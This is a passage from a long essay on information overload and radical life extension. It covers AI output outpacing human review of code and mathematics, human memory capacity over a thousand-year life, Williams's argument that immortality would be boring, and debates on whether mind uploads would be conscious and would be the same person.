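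Worse decisions are much less serious than a breakdown, and no mass breakdown of the kind Toffler feared has happened in the more than fifty years since his warning, despite the internet and the smartphone. That is reassuring about change at the pace of the past half-century, but much less so about an intelligence explosion that fitted the same amount of change into a few years.

### Code and proofs

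Programmers and mathematicians already work with machines that produce more than they can read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double each engineer's output with AI. Developers there propose code changes as "pull requests", which colleagues are supposed to review. By April 2026 there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

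The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers gave careful attention to the same amount of work and let the rest through. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so quality did not suddenly collapse, although He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and does not capture how hard the code will be to maintain.

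Mathematicians can't so easily accept results they have no time to study, because they want to understand a proof as well as know that it is correct. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, after thousands of AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours. Three days later, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can speed up research. But according to Crónica's *Élite matemática mundial alerta choque entre la IA y los objetivos* (2026), they warn that the faster claims arrive, true or false, the harder they are to check, to mine for new methods and to connect with earlier work. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* quotes their view that the processes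 leading to understanding "invariably take time and are based on human interaction".

In October, OpenAI released 722 papers at once. At a week per paper, one person would need almost 14 years to read them all. The critical blog post *Slopocalypse* describes scrolling through the titles for a long time, only to find that they were a fraction of the total. The mathematician Vamsi Pritham Pingali told The Indian Express, in *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, that OpenAI's model had solved entire research programmes, leaving the young researchers who worked on them little time to adapt. Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’* that Tao was doing very little mathematics and described himself as "on a war footing".

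### Letting AI do the reading

AI can also check, select and explain, so it might relieve some of the overload it causes. Checking is the easiest of these tasks to hand over. Referees spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, and could not certify all of it, so Hales set out to have a computer check it. Programs such as Lean now verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. Once Lean accepts a proof, nobody has to search it for mistakes, though someone should confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

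A proof may be correct even if nobody understands it. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that groups of mathematicians can interpret such results together. They already do this with the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, too many for any one person to absorb fully. But mathematicians wrote that proof over decades, which gave its readers time to keep up.

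The evidence is mixed on whether AI can judge what deserves attention. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. About 82 per cent of the points that only AI reviewers raised were correct. But a panel of three AI reviewers matched only 46 per cent of a human panel's specific criticisms, and AI reviewers repeated one another much more than people did. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at a large AI conference in which 54 per cent of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 49 per cent thought the reviews had missed points a human would probably have caught.

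People may end up relying on AI reviewers anyway. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, points out that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a reviewing cycle. Kostakos expects that AI will eventually both write and review papers.

Better models should miss less, but a reader would still have trouble knowing when to trust their summaries. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes an AI-written survey of research that seemed competent at first. A reader had to know the field to spot its faults and read the original papers to fix them. People who use summaries because they don't have time to read the originals don't have time to check the summaries either.

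An unchecked AI summary is good enough for many purposes. Reading five-minute summaries of OpenAI's 722 papers would take about 60 hours, and most people can ignore the papers altogether, as they have always ignored research mathematics. The difficulty is greater for people who have to approve what machines produce, such as the reviewers at He and colleagues' company, because relying on an AI summary means trusting one machine's report on another.

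## A mind that lives for centuries

Someone who lived to 1,000 would have to cope with far more input in total, but no more on any one day. Whether or not medicine could keep a body alive that long, an upload running 1,000 times faster than normal would get through the same thousand years in one year of outside time. Nobody has lived nearly that long, so the evidence comes from measurements of memory, changes in minds over ordinary lifetimes, and philosophers' arguments about imaginary people who live much longer.

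### Room for a thousand years

The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much people remember without guessing how the brain stores it. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986), he put the total for a normal adult at around a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. As the computer scientist Ralph Merkle explains in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988), Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took sensitive tests minutes to days later. He compared their results with those of people who had never met the material, so that he could subtract correct guesses. He then divided the information people retained by the time they spent learning it, and got very nearly two bits a second for every kind of material.

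Someone who sleeps eight hours a night is awake for about 21 million seconds a year. Over 1,000 years, two bits a second comes to

1,000 × 21 million × 2 ≈ 4 × 10^10 bits,

or about 5 gigabytes, roughly the contents of a DVD. This is probably too high for facts and events, because people go on forgetting after the few days that the tests covered. But it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle, which Landauer did not measure.

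Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated the space available by asking how many different strengths a synapse can have. They looked in rat brains for places where one nerve fibre had made two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses in such a pair have received the same signals, so any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets their strength. The paired synapses were almost the same size, and size is a good guide to strength. Since synapses across the sample varied 60-fold in size, there was room for about 26 distinguishable strengths, or 4.7 bits (2^4.7 ≈ 26).

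Merkle cites estimates of between 10^13 and 10^15 synapses in a human brain.

| Synapses | Capacity at 4.7 bits each | Compared with 1,000 years of learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^13 bits | 1,100 times as much |
| 10^14 | 5 × 10^14 bits | 11,000 times as much |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^15 bits | 110,000 times as much |

Seventeen pairs of synapses from one region of the rat brain are weak evidence for a claim about people. But even if people kept all of the ten bits a second that Zheng and Meister attribute to human behaviour, 1,000 years would fill less than a two-thousandth of the middle estimate. That estimate could be 1,000 times too high and still leave spare capacity.

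### Forgetting with room to spare

These capacities are what an ideal observer could read by inspecting every synapse, but a brain has no such observer. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia*, a paper on models of memory, distinguishes this upper limit from the amount that a network of neurons can both store and safely retrieve.

The trouble is that memories share synapses. As Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, explain, when each synapse has only a limited number of strengths, new memories automatically overwrite old ones. A simple model shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that every new memory resets a random fraction *f* of a network's *N* synapses. After *n* more memories, only (1 − f)^n of an old memory's changes are left. The old memory becomes unreadable when this remnant is no stronger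 than the random variation in the rest of the network, which happens after roughly

n = ln(f√N) / f

further memories. With ten billion synapses and *f* at 1 per cent, that is about 690 memories. With a trillion synapses it is about 920. A hundredfold increase in hardware therefore extends memory by only a third.

Real brains must do better than this, or nobody would remember last year. Changing fewer synapses per memory helps a lot. If each memory resets only 0.001 per cent of a trillion synapses, about 230,000 memories stay readable, though each begins 1,000 times fainter. Barrett and van Rossum also found that, with good learning rules, limited synapses can perform nearly as well as unlimited ones if the number per neuron doesn't exceed a certain level, which is comparable to what biologists find. Revisiting a memory also strengthens it. But a 900-year-old who wanted to keep a whole childhood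 would have to keep revisiting it, and would remember less of the centuries that followed.

Even an intact memory can be hard to find. The psychologist John Anderson showed in 1974 that the more facts people have learned about someone, the longer they take to recognise any one of those facts. A person with 900 birthdays to remember would have the same problem on a larger scale. Landauer speculated that people recall facts flexibly because their brains have far more capacity than they use. If so, recall would get worse long before memory was full, and an upload whose designers trimmed its spare capacity might be forgetful from the start.

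Edelman (2018), in *Identity, Immortality, Happiness*, disputes the idea that a mind must forget because searching its memories takes too much work. Programmers can store similar items together, so that a computer finds a match in an enormous collection without looking through all of it. Search time therefore need not grow in proportion to the size of a memory, though this doesn't show that brains can do the same.

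Some knowledge lasts a long time. After 22 years, one psychologist still had much of the speed he had gained from about 70 sessions of practice at spotting targets in visual displays. Former students of a psychology course forgot the names of researchers sooner than the concepts, and over long intervals they did not realise how much they still remembered correctly. A 1,000-year-old would therefore probably keep the skills, languages and general knowledge they still used, but forget most of the particular days on which they had learned them.

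Such a person could keep 5 gigabytes of records on any phone, but reading that they were once married in Lisbon would not be the same as remembering it. Edelman doubts that a digital store, even one wired into the brain, could ever feel like memory. He also cites evidence that a larger long-term memory could interfere with working memory and make it harder to see what different experiences have in common.

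None of this would stop a mind from functioning. People of 80 have already forgotten most of the days of their lives and seldom feel harmed by it. Forgetting keeps the amount they remember manageable, but it also weakens their connection to the past.

### Stiffness in old minds

A mind with plenty of room for new memories might still stop learning. In 2015 Joshua Hartshorne and Laura Germine published results from online tests of nearly 50,000 people. Speed on simple mental tasks peaked in the late teens, short-term memory some years later, and vocabulary in the sixties or later. Because the tests compared people of different ages rather than following the same people over time, some of the differences may reflect schooling rather than aging.

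In 2006, Brent Roberts and colleagues combined 92 studies that had followed people over time and found that openness to new experience rose in youth, changed little in middle age and declined after about 60. Training can counter this decline. In a 2012 experiment, Joshua Jackson and colleagues gave people aged 60 to 94 a 16-week course of reasoning exercises and puzzles, and they became more open than a group still waiting for the course.

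How a mind would change over centuries depends on why minds slow down with age. If they slow down because ageing damages the brain, a treatment that repaired the damage would restore their speed, and a healthy 300-year-old might learn like a 25-year-old. Experiments on mice offer some support. Saul Villeda and colleagues reported in 2014 that injecting old mice with blood plasma from young ones improved their performance on tests of learning and memory. The old mice kept whatever they had learned in life, so the state of their bodies must have caused at least part of their handicap.

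If experience itself causes older people's apparent cognitive deficits, repairing the brain would not help. Michael Ramscar and colleagues argued in *The Myth of Cognitive Decline* (2014) that experience is the cause. They trained computer models on different amounts of text, and those trained on more text showed some of the same apparent deficits as older people, though the models had not aged. Older people are especially bad at memorising arbitrary pairs of words, such as "cabbage" and "pen", but do much better with pairs like "baby" and "cries". On Ramscar's account, decades of reading have taught them that cabbages and pens are unrelated, and they must overcome that knowledge to learn the pair.

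This probably explains part of the decline in tests that use words and names. It is a less convincing explanation for the slowing of simple reactions, such as pressing a button when a light comes on, because there is hardly any knowledge to interfere. Both causes seem to contribute, and nobody knows how much each does.

An emulated mind's hardware could be replaced while its experience accumulated. Robin Hanson predicts in *The Age of Em* that emulated minds, or "ems", would still grow rigid. He compares them to large pieces of software, which become harder to change as programmers adapt them to one task after another. He thinks ems could no longer compete with younger minds after perhaps a century or two of subjective experience. They could then retire and run slowly and cheaply for as long as they liked, while employers made new copies from versions saved in their prime. At 1,000 times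 human speed, a two-century career would take about ten weeks of outside time.

Hanson's estimate of a century or two is a guess, because it relies on an analogy with software. Programs decay partly because programmers make hurried changes to code they don't understand, whereas a brain adjusts itself throughout life. Engineers might loosen an old emulation's habits by making its synapses more changeable, but the experiments on fearful mice suggest that it could lose some of its memories as a result.

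A rigid mind can still be sane. In a stable society, a 300-year-old with settled habits and an immense vocabulary might do very well. The same person would struggle during a technological singularity, when those habits went out of date every few months. Long life and fast change may therefore be harder to bear together than separately.

### The Makropulos argument

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that a very long life would eventually stop being worth living, even for someone with a perfect memory and a flexible mind. His essay *The Makropulos Case* (1973) discusses Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a play by Karel Čapek, who took an elixir of life and has been 42 for 300 years. Everything has become joyless to her, so she refuses another dose and dies.

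Williams's argument starts from a distinction between two kinds of desire. Some desires are conditional on being alive. Someone who expects to be alive next week wants not to have toothache, but avoiding toothache is no reason to go on living. Other desires, which he called categorical, do give a reason to go on, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up. Williams then posed a dilemma:

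- If Elina's character stays the same, her categorical desires are limited. Given enough time, everything that could happen to a person like her and mean something to her will have happened, and she will be bored for good.
- If her character changes enough to supply new categorical desires, the future life may be full of interest, but it no longer answers to the desires that made her want to live on.

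The changed Elina might still count as the same person, but Williams thought this was not enough. He thought she must also be able to see now why that future would be worth having.

Edelman reaches a similar conclusion from biology. People evolved to enjoy novelty, which helped them learn about a changing world, and to tire of familiar pleasures, which kept them exploring. New experiences therefore fill up a finite memory and eventually displace the ones that made someone who they are. He concludes that people can have at most two of three things: an effectively unlimited life, joy in new experience, and an identity that preserves the whole of their past. More memory would not help, because enough new experience would swamp the old self even if nothing were lost.

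By Landauer's figures, a brain would not run out of space for millions of years, so memory loss over 1,000 years would come from overwriting and interference. Edelman's demand for a complete past is also very strict, though he allows for normal forgetting. He concedes that his argument does not apply to anyone content with a more fluid identity, which most people already have.

### Whether boredom is inevitable

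In *Why Immortality is Not so Bad*, the philosopher John Martin Fischer (1994) argued against the half of the dilemma that concerns a fixed character. He agreed that some pleasures exhaust themselves. A person who climbs a mountain to overcome a fear of heights has no reason to do it twice. But people who have enjoyed good food, sex, music or prayer want them again after a while, and a life with a suitable mix of pleasures could stay attractive however long it lasted. Fischer added that ordinary lives are worth living despite long stretches of boredom, so it is unfair to require an endless life to contain none.

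Williams could answer that Elina had music and good food for 300 years and lost her taste for them, so her problem was not a shortage of things to do. Someone who read one book a week for 1,000 years would finish about 52,000 books, fewer than British publishers release in a single year, but that supply would not help a person who had stopped caring about books. The question is whether repetition causes such indifference.

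In *Immortality without boredom*, Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009) draw on psychologists' distinction between situational boredom, a reaction to a particular dull or repetitive activity, and habitual boredom, a lasting inability to take an interest in anything much. Elina suffers from habitual boredom. Repetition explains situational boredom, which goes away when the activity changes, but habitual boredom seems to depend more on a person's temperament and state of mind than on how often they have done things. Bortolotti and Nagasawa conclude that Williams gave no good reason to think a long life must end in habitual boredom.

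Evidence from ordinary lifetimes gives them limited support. In 2017, Alycia Chin and colleagues reported that, among nearly 4,000 American adults who recorded their feelings through the day, older people were bored less often than younger ones. If repetition steadily wore out the capacity for interest, we would expect the opposite. But the oldest had lived perhaps 80 or 90 years, and Elina's trouble might not begin until 200. Forgetting would also help prevent boredom, because a novel last read four centuries ago would seem nearly new.

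A different argument for inevitable boredom relies on infinite time. Edelman quotes the philosophers Thomson and Bodington, who reason that if someone could possibly exhaust every source of meaning, then given eternity they necessarily will. This does not follow, because the risk of exhausting them could shrink over time. If the risk stays at 0.1 per cent a year, an immortal will almost certainly exhaust them eventually, and has a 63 per cent chance of doing so within 1,000 years. But if the risk is 1 per cent in the first year and halves every year after that, the chance that it ever happens is below 2 per cent. Whether boredom is inevitable therefore depends on whether people get better at living with time, which is a question about psychology.

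Toddlers are a counterexample to the other half of the dilemma, about a changed character. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) points out that a toddler has good reason to live to adulthood, even though the adult will care about things the toddler would never consider. The same should then hold for a 40-year-old who could live to 400. One could object that a toddler has no considered plans to abandon, whereas a 40-year-old may have devoted their life to a cause that their later self will find silly. But adults also change their religion, politics or profession, and few conclude that it would have been better to die before the change.

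Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's conclusion. Some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living for ever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. This is a serious warning against immortality that nobody could end, but it has less force against radical life extension, because a person who relied on repeated treatments could decline the next one, as Elina did.

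### Methuselah and the fading past

The philosophers David Lewis and Derek Parfit agreed on most of the facts about how people change over time but drew different conclusions about long lives. Their disagreement starts from two relations that Parfit (1971) distinguished in *Personal Identity*. Connectedness consists of direct links, as when a person remembers an earlier experience, carries out an earlier intention or keeps an old character trait. It comes in degrees and weakens over the years. Psychological continuity needs only an overlapping chain of such links. If a man of 900 remembers being 800, and at 800 he remembered being 700, and so on back to childhood, he is continuous with the child even if no direct link between them remains.

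Lewis applied these ideas to Methuselah, who in the Bible lives for 969 years. Lewis (1983), in his *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, treats a person as a group of short stages, all related to one another, to which no further stage could be added. To have a definite number, Lewis supposed that connectedness ends after 137 years. Methuselah at 10 and Methuselah at 500 are then stages of different people. Any unbroken 137-year stretch of his life is a person, and these stretches overlap. Counting only those that begin on a birthday, including the day of his birth, there are 833 of them, and 138 share his body on his 500th birthday. Lewis avoided the absurd result that 138 people are present at once by counting people who share their present stage as one.

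This position is unusual because, as *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) notes, most psychological theories of identity let a future person be you without any direct connection to you now, as long as a chain of connections links the two. Parfit also objected to Lewis's description of Methuselah. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, he distinguishes saying that Methuselah will be "a different person", meaning that he will have changed a great deal, from saying that he will no longer exist and somebody else will. Only a break in continuity would justify the second claim, and Methuselah's life has no such break.

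If Lewis is right, a body that medicine kept alive for 1,000 years would belong to a succession of people, none of whom lasted more than about 137 years. Even Elina's 300 years would have been too long for one person. Someone who wanted treatment for the sake of the later people would be acting rather like a parent.

Parfit's view also implies that it can't be irrational to care less about a distant future in which fewer of one's present hopes, loves and ideals survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* explains that many people assume they have reason for special concern about a future person only if that person will be them. Identity is all or nothing, so on this assumption Methuselah's 900th year should matter to him as much as next year. Parfit held that what matters is the underlying mental relation, which comes in degrees.

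Parfit gave no rate at which concern should fall, but a hypothetical one shows the effect. Suppose connectedness halves every 50 years and a person's concern falls with it. The next 80 years would then count as much as 48 years at full weight, and the next 1,000 as much as 72. The extra 920 years would add only about 50% to the value the person now places on the future.

If people's psychological connection to their future selves weakens over centuries, they have reason to want a 1,000-year life less keenly than its length suggests, but no reason to want it to end. At 500, a person would be as closely connected to the following decade as anyone is today, and would have as much reason to want to see it. Parfit suggested in a note that giving less weight to one's own far future might be morally questionable even if it is rational, because later selves have no say in the decision. For example,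 someone of 40 who neglected their health because the person they would be at 400 was almost a stranger would leave that person to suffer the consequences.

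## Whether an upload would be conscious and the same person

An upload might remember a person's whole life yet feel nothing, or it might be conscious but a new person with the old one's memories. Both possibilities matter for the adaptation objection. An upload without experiences could not suffer from missing senses or centuries of boredom, even if it said it did. If the upload is conscious but a new person, that new person would have to adapt, and the person who was scanned would have died.

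An upload could be conscious without being the person who was scanned. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, makes this point with an imaginary twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin presumably has experiences just like his. But if someone killed Chalmers, he would be dead, and the twin's survival would be a consolation at best.

### Replacing a brain piece by piece

A being is conscious, in the sense that matters here, if there is something it is like to be that being. Nobody can measure this directly, and there is no generally accepted theory of how brains produce it. Chalmers therefore relies on a thought experiment, which the roboticist Hans Moravec had made popular in the 1980s. Tiny robots enter a brain, and each one learns how a single neuron behaves and then takes over its work, until no neurons remain. The argument runs as follows:

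1. For every part of the brain that affects how it works, there could be an artificial part that responds to each signal exactly as the original does.
2. If robots swap the parts one at a time, the person will behave at every stage as they would have done anyway, and will go on saying that they are conscious.
3. During the swaps, the person's experience must vanish suddenly, fade gradually or stay.
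4. It does not vanish suddenly.
5. It does not fade.
6. So it stays, and the fully artificial brain is conscious.

Chalmers assumes the first step for the sake of argument. It would be false if neurons did something that no computer can calculate, as the physicist Roger Penrose believes. The second step follows from the first, because muscles receive the same signals as before.

To support the fourth step, Chalmers supposes that experience ended when the robots replaced one particular neuron. The robots could start again and replace that neuron in ten smaller stages. Experience would then either fade over those stages or end at one of them, and the robots could divide that stage again. Eventually, experience would either fade or depend entirely on one minute component. Chalmers finds the second possibility extremely unlikely.

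The argument depends mostly on its fifth step. If experience faded, a person halfway through might see a red sunset in black and white while admiring it and sincerely believing that it looked red. Their memory and reasoning would work as well as ever, yet they would be completely wrong about their own experience. Chalmers calls this implausible but not impossible, so the argument shows at most that its conclusion is likely.

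It also shows only that the upload would have some experience. Chalmers uses a variant to argue that the experience would be of the same kind. Surgeons install an artificial copy of someone's visual circuits beside the originals, and a switch controls which set the rest of the brain uses. If tomatoes looked red with one set and blue with the other, flicking the switch back and forth would change the colour the person saw. But the person could not notice the change, because both sets send the same signals to the rest of the brain.

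### Whether anyone would notice a loss

Moravec wrote that "you should experience no difference" when a simulation takes over from a few of your neurons. Gubrud, a physicist, replies on a blog of the journal *The New Atlantis* that noticing no difference doesn't show that you are still there. If a bomb destroys a brain faster than signals can cross it, the victim notices nothing either. Gubrud also objects to Moravec's claim that the patient has "not lost consciousness" by the end of the procedure, because it assumes that consciousness is a single thing that is either present or absent. Experiments in psychology suggest that brains create its apparent unity from many processes.

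The bomb example answers Moravec's wording well but Chalmers's argument less well. A bomb victim has no beliefs afterwards, but someone with a half-artificial brain would go on forming them, and Chalmers argues that those beliefs could hardly be so mistaken. Gubrud's remark about unity is more useful to a sceptic, because a mind made of many processes might lose them one by one.

The philosopher John Searle imagined in 1992 how such a loss might feel. The patient wants to cry out that they are going blind, but hears their own voice report seeing a red object. This version fails if the replacement parts are perfect, because wanting to cry out would be a new thought, and a brain whose parts all respond exactly as before would not produce it.

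Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, describes a loss that the patient never detects. People with Alzheimer's disease often become aware of their decline when they fail at something they used to do easily. Someone whose implants took over each lost ability would never fail, so nothing would alert them that they were losing parts of their mind. Agar also considers a test in which surgeons replace the parts of a brain that do arithmetic, store the originals, and ask the patient to multiply 5 by 5. The patient would probably report nothing odd, but they would say the same if the implant calculated without being conscious and passed the answer to the parts of the brain that still were.

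People can be wrong about their experience. In a rare condition called Anton's syndrome, patients who have lost their sight through brain damage insist that they can see. However, they also walk into furniture and invent descriptions of the room, so their judgement is evidently impaired too. Chalmers's patient would have no such impairment, so it is harder to believe that the patient could be wrong in this way. But that argument rests only on what seems believable, and partial uploads could not settle the question, because they would give the same reports whether or not their experience had faded.

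### Programs, living cells and integrated information

In his best-known argument, Searle tries to show that no program is enough to produce a mind. He imagines himself locked in a room, using an English rule book to choose which Chinese characters to pass out in reply to those that come in. His replies are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word, and he thinks the room doesn't either. He argues that a computer also only handles symbols, so a computer simulation of a brain would imitate thought without producing it.

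In *Mind uploading*, the philosopher Pigliucci (2014) argues similarly against Chalmers. His favourite comparison is with photosynthesis, which a computer can simulate in detail without making any sugar. According to a review on the website of IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology, he has two objections to the view that minds are computations and two to functionalism. According to the review, some of his arguments have merit, but others don't address what Chalmers says. For instance, Chalmers needs to assume only that a computer could calculate how each part of a brain responds, which is a weaker claim than that thinking is the manipulation of symbols.

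Functionalists usually answer Searle that the man in the room is only one component, like a neuron, and that understanding would belong to the whole system. Chalmers replies to the volcano comparison that a simulated rainstorm is dry because wetness depends on the material, whereas a simulated computer really is a computer because being one depends only on how the parts interact. He uses the replacement argument to support his view that consciousness also depends only on how the parts interact.

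He adds that nobody knows how neurons produce experience, just as nobody knows how silicon could. This is a fair point, but everyone knows from their own case that neurons do produce it, and there is no such evidence about silicon.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth suspects that consciousness depends on being alive. In his account, the brain's most basic task is to predict and regulate the state of the body, and emotions and moods are how this regulation feels from the inside. The regulation extends down to single cells, which constantly use energy to repair and rebuild themselves. Software can move from one computer to another, but Seth doubts that what a brain does can be separated from what it is. He also questions the first step of the replacement argument. Some neurons may fire partly to clear their own metabolic waste, so a perfect substitute might need a metabolism of its own.

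A functionalist can reply that an emulation need only calculate when the waste would have made the neuron fire. It would then produce the right signals without any actual waste. Seth could accept this and still deny that calculating metabolism produces any experience. But he would then have to accept that experience could disappear without affecting anything the person says or believes, which Chalmers finds incredible.

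Supporters of integrated information theory accept this consequence. The theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, measures consciousness by a quantity called Φ (phi). Roughly, Φ is high when the parts of a system affect one another in so many ways that the whole has causal powers its parts would lack if separated. Φ depends on the machine's physical connections, not on its program. In an ordinary computer, each component directly affects only a few others, so Φ is tiny even when the program simulates 86 billion richly connected neurons.

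In Chalmers's account of gradual replacement, the new parts can be either chips put where the neurons were or processes in a distant computer, connected by radio. According to the theory, chips with the same physical connections as the neurons might preserve experience, but moving the neurons' functions to an ordinary computer would gradually eliminate it, although the person would behave identically in both cases.

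Functionalists doubt a measure that can separate experience so completely from thought and behaviour. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that, by the theory's own mathematics, a large enough grid of simple logic gates would be more conscious than a human, even if it did nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted the result, but most people would probably count it against the theory. If the theory is right, conscious uploads would still be possible, but they would need unusual hardware.

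Agar also worries that an upload run much faster than a brain might feel nothing. The brain's fastest processes, such as those that keep people upright, are unconscious, so perhaps thoughts that pass too quickly can't be conscious. A functionalist would find this unlikely, because the whole emulation speeds up together, so no thought becomes shorter relative to the others. If Agar is right, engineers could slow the emulation down, but this would remove one of the attractions of uploading.

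### Mandelbaum's dilemma

Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, finds that whether a copy of the brain's wiring would be enough for a mind depends on what makes a mental state conscious. On one theory, a state is conscious if the mind has a thought about it. On another, it is conscious if it is available to many processes at once, such as speech, reasoning and movement. Both theories describe what a state does, so both allow for conscious uploads. The philosopher Ned Block defends a biological theory, on which consciousness requires the brain's particular electrical and chemical machinery.

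Block's evidence includes an experiment on short-term vision in which people glimpse three rows of four letters. If a cue picks out one row just after the letters disappear, they can name three or four letters from that row, whichever it is. Without a cue, they can name only three or four of the twelve, though they seem to have seen them all. Block concludes that people experience more than they can report, so experience can't consist in being available for report. A functionalist could answer that the cue shows every row was available, and that people ran out of time or memory before they could report the rest. Mandelbaum says only that the biological theory is still viable.

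He mainly argues that functionalists face difficulties too, because a wiring diagram leaves out the hormones and neuromodulators that shape a person's moods. Defenders of emulation must therefore either accept the biological theory, which rules out conscious uploads on computers, or say that the important functions lie below the level of neurons, in which case copying the wiring is not enough.

The second option would delay uploading and make it harder, but uploading would still be possible in principle. This option doesn't affect Chalmers's argument, which also covers parts smaller than neurons wherever those parts matter.

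Mandelbaum also warns that an emulation without feelings might lack motivation. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, and on many theories a creature with no desires has no beliefs either. Such uploads would be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to direct. This would be a serious problem for an emulation that left the chemicals out, but one that included their effects on the neurons would at least act as though it were motivated.

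Leaving them out could also produce the wrong person. Mandelbaum asks whether a sluggish copy could be you if you were full of energy. It might be, since people survive large changes of temperament, but the example shows that uploading could fail by degrees.

### Three views and four cases

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. On psychological views, you survive as whoever has the right kind of psychological continuity with you, the chain of mental links that Parfit described. On biological views, you survive as long as your living brain or body does. On further-fact views, being you is something beyond the physical and psychological facts, such as having a particular soul.

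The table assumes that uploads are conscious and shows what each view implies about four procedures.

| Procedure | Psychological view | Biological view | Further-fact view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scan destroys the brain and one upload wakes | You survive, if a scan is an acceptable way to carry on the chain | You die | You survive only if the further fact carries over, which no test could show |
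| A scan leaves the original alive | Both continue your psychology, so the view needs an extra rule to choose between them | You are the original | Presumably you are the original |
| Artificial parts gradually replace the brain | You survive | You die at some point, perhaps without a sharp boundary | Unknown, as with the destructive scan |
| A scan destroys the brain and two uploads wake | Both have an equal claim, but they can't both be you | You die | At most one is you, and nobody could tell which |

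Having two uploads of you creates a logical problem. If you are the same person as each upload, then the uploads are the same person as each other, even though one might be reading in Oslo while the other is asleep in Lima.

A common extra rule is that you survive as your closest continuer, the later being most closely related to you, provided nothing else is equally close. You are then the original if the original brain survives, and the upload if it doesn't. The rule gives convenient answers but makes survival depend on events elsewhere. Suppose an upload wakes in one building while a technician in another forgets to destroy the original brain. Under this rule the upload is not you, but an identical upload would have been you if the technician had remembered.

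### Chalmers for and against survival

Chalmers presents one argument on each side. The argument against survival begins with a scan that leaves the original, Dave, unharmed. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. Most people would say that Dave is BioDave, who keeps Dave's house and friends, and that DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave isn't Dave when the old brain survives, it is hard to see how destroying that brain could turn him into Dave. So a destructive scan would kill Dave and leave a copy.

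The starting point may be less secure than it looks. DigiDave, the upload, remembers lying down in the scanner and then waking in the computer, so he will say the transfer worked, while BioDave, the original, will say it failed. *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, an essay from the emulation group Carboncopies, objects that people simply let the original's judgement overrule the upload's. The objection is fair, but the upload's confidence proves nothing either, because DigiDave would feel just as sure if he were a new person with Dave's memories.

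The argument for survival starts with a thought experiment about gradual replacement. Each month for 100 months, surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain with silicon circuits that do the same job. It seems hard to believe that a 1 per cent change could end his life. If he survives every replacement, the wholly artificial Dave at the end is still Dave. Anyone who denies this must say either that one small replacement kills him or that he dies gradually. Chalmers objects that if Dave dies gradually, the brain's ordinary replacement of its own matter might be gradually killing all of us too.

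Someone with a biological view can resist the comparison. A living brain turns food into more living brain, whereas silicon circuits replace the living tissue with something else. Arguments from small steps are also risky. Parfit imagined surgeons who gradually replace a person's cells with ones modelled on Greta Garbo's until the patient is just like Garbo. No single step seems fatal, but it is hard to believe that the original person is still there at the end. Dave's case is much stronger because his psychology doesn't change in this way, so its support comes from the continuity of his mind rather than the smallness of the steps.

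Chalmers therefore relies most on continuity of consciousness. If Dave stays awake throughout and no replacement interrupts his stream of experience, then a single stream runs from beginning to end, and it is natural to say that one person had it.

If Dave can survive the procedure over years, he can presumably survive it over hours, then minutes, then seconds. A destructive scan that replaces the whole brain at once is the limit of this series, so perhaps he survives that too. Chalmers thinks the best reply is that the intermediate stages matter. Replacing a ship's planks one by one, even quickly, preserves the ship, but building a duplicate from new planks arguably creates a second ship.

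Chalmers leans towards optimism about destructive scanning, but is unsure enough that he would hesitate to undergo it. He would happily choose gradual uploading if his body were failing. Weber defends a firmer version of this position in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, arguing that people can survive gradual replacement but not scanning and copying. Wiley and Koene (2016) take the opposing view in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, that preferring gradual methods is a mistake.

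### Pessimists about every method

In a reply to Chalmers's chapter in *Intelligence Unbound* (Blackford and Broderick, 2014), the philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider ask what sort of thing a person would have to be for uploading to work. Ordinary objects follow continuous paths through space, but in an instant upload a person would disappear from a skull and reappear in a computer, perhaps in another city, with only data travelling in between. The same data could also go to several computers, and a person can't be in all of them.

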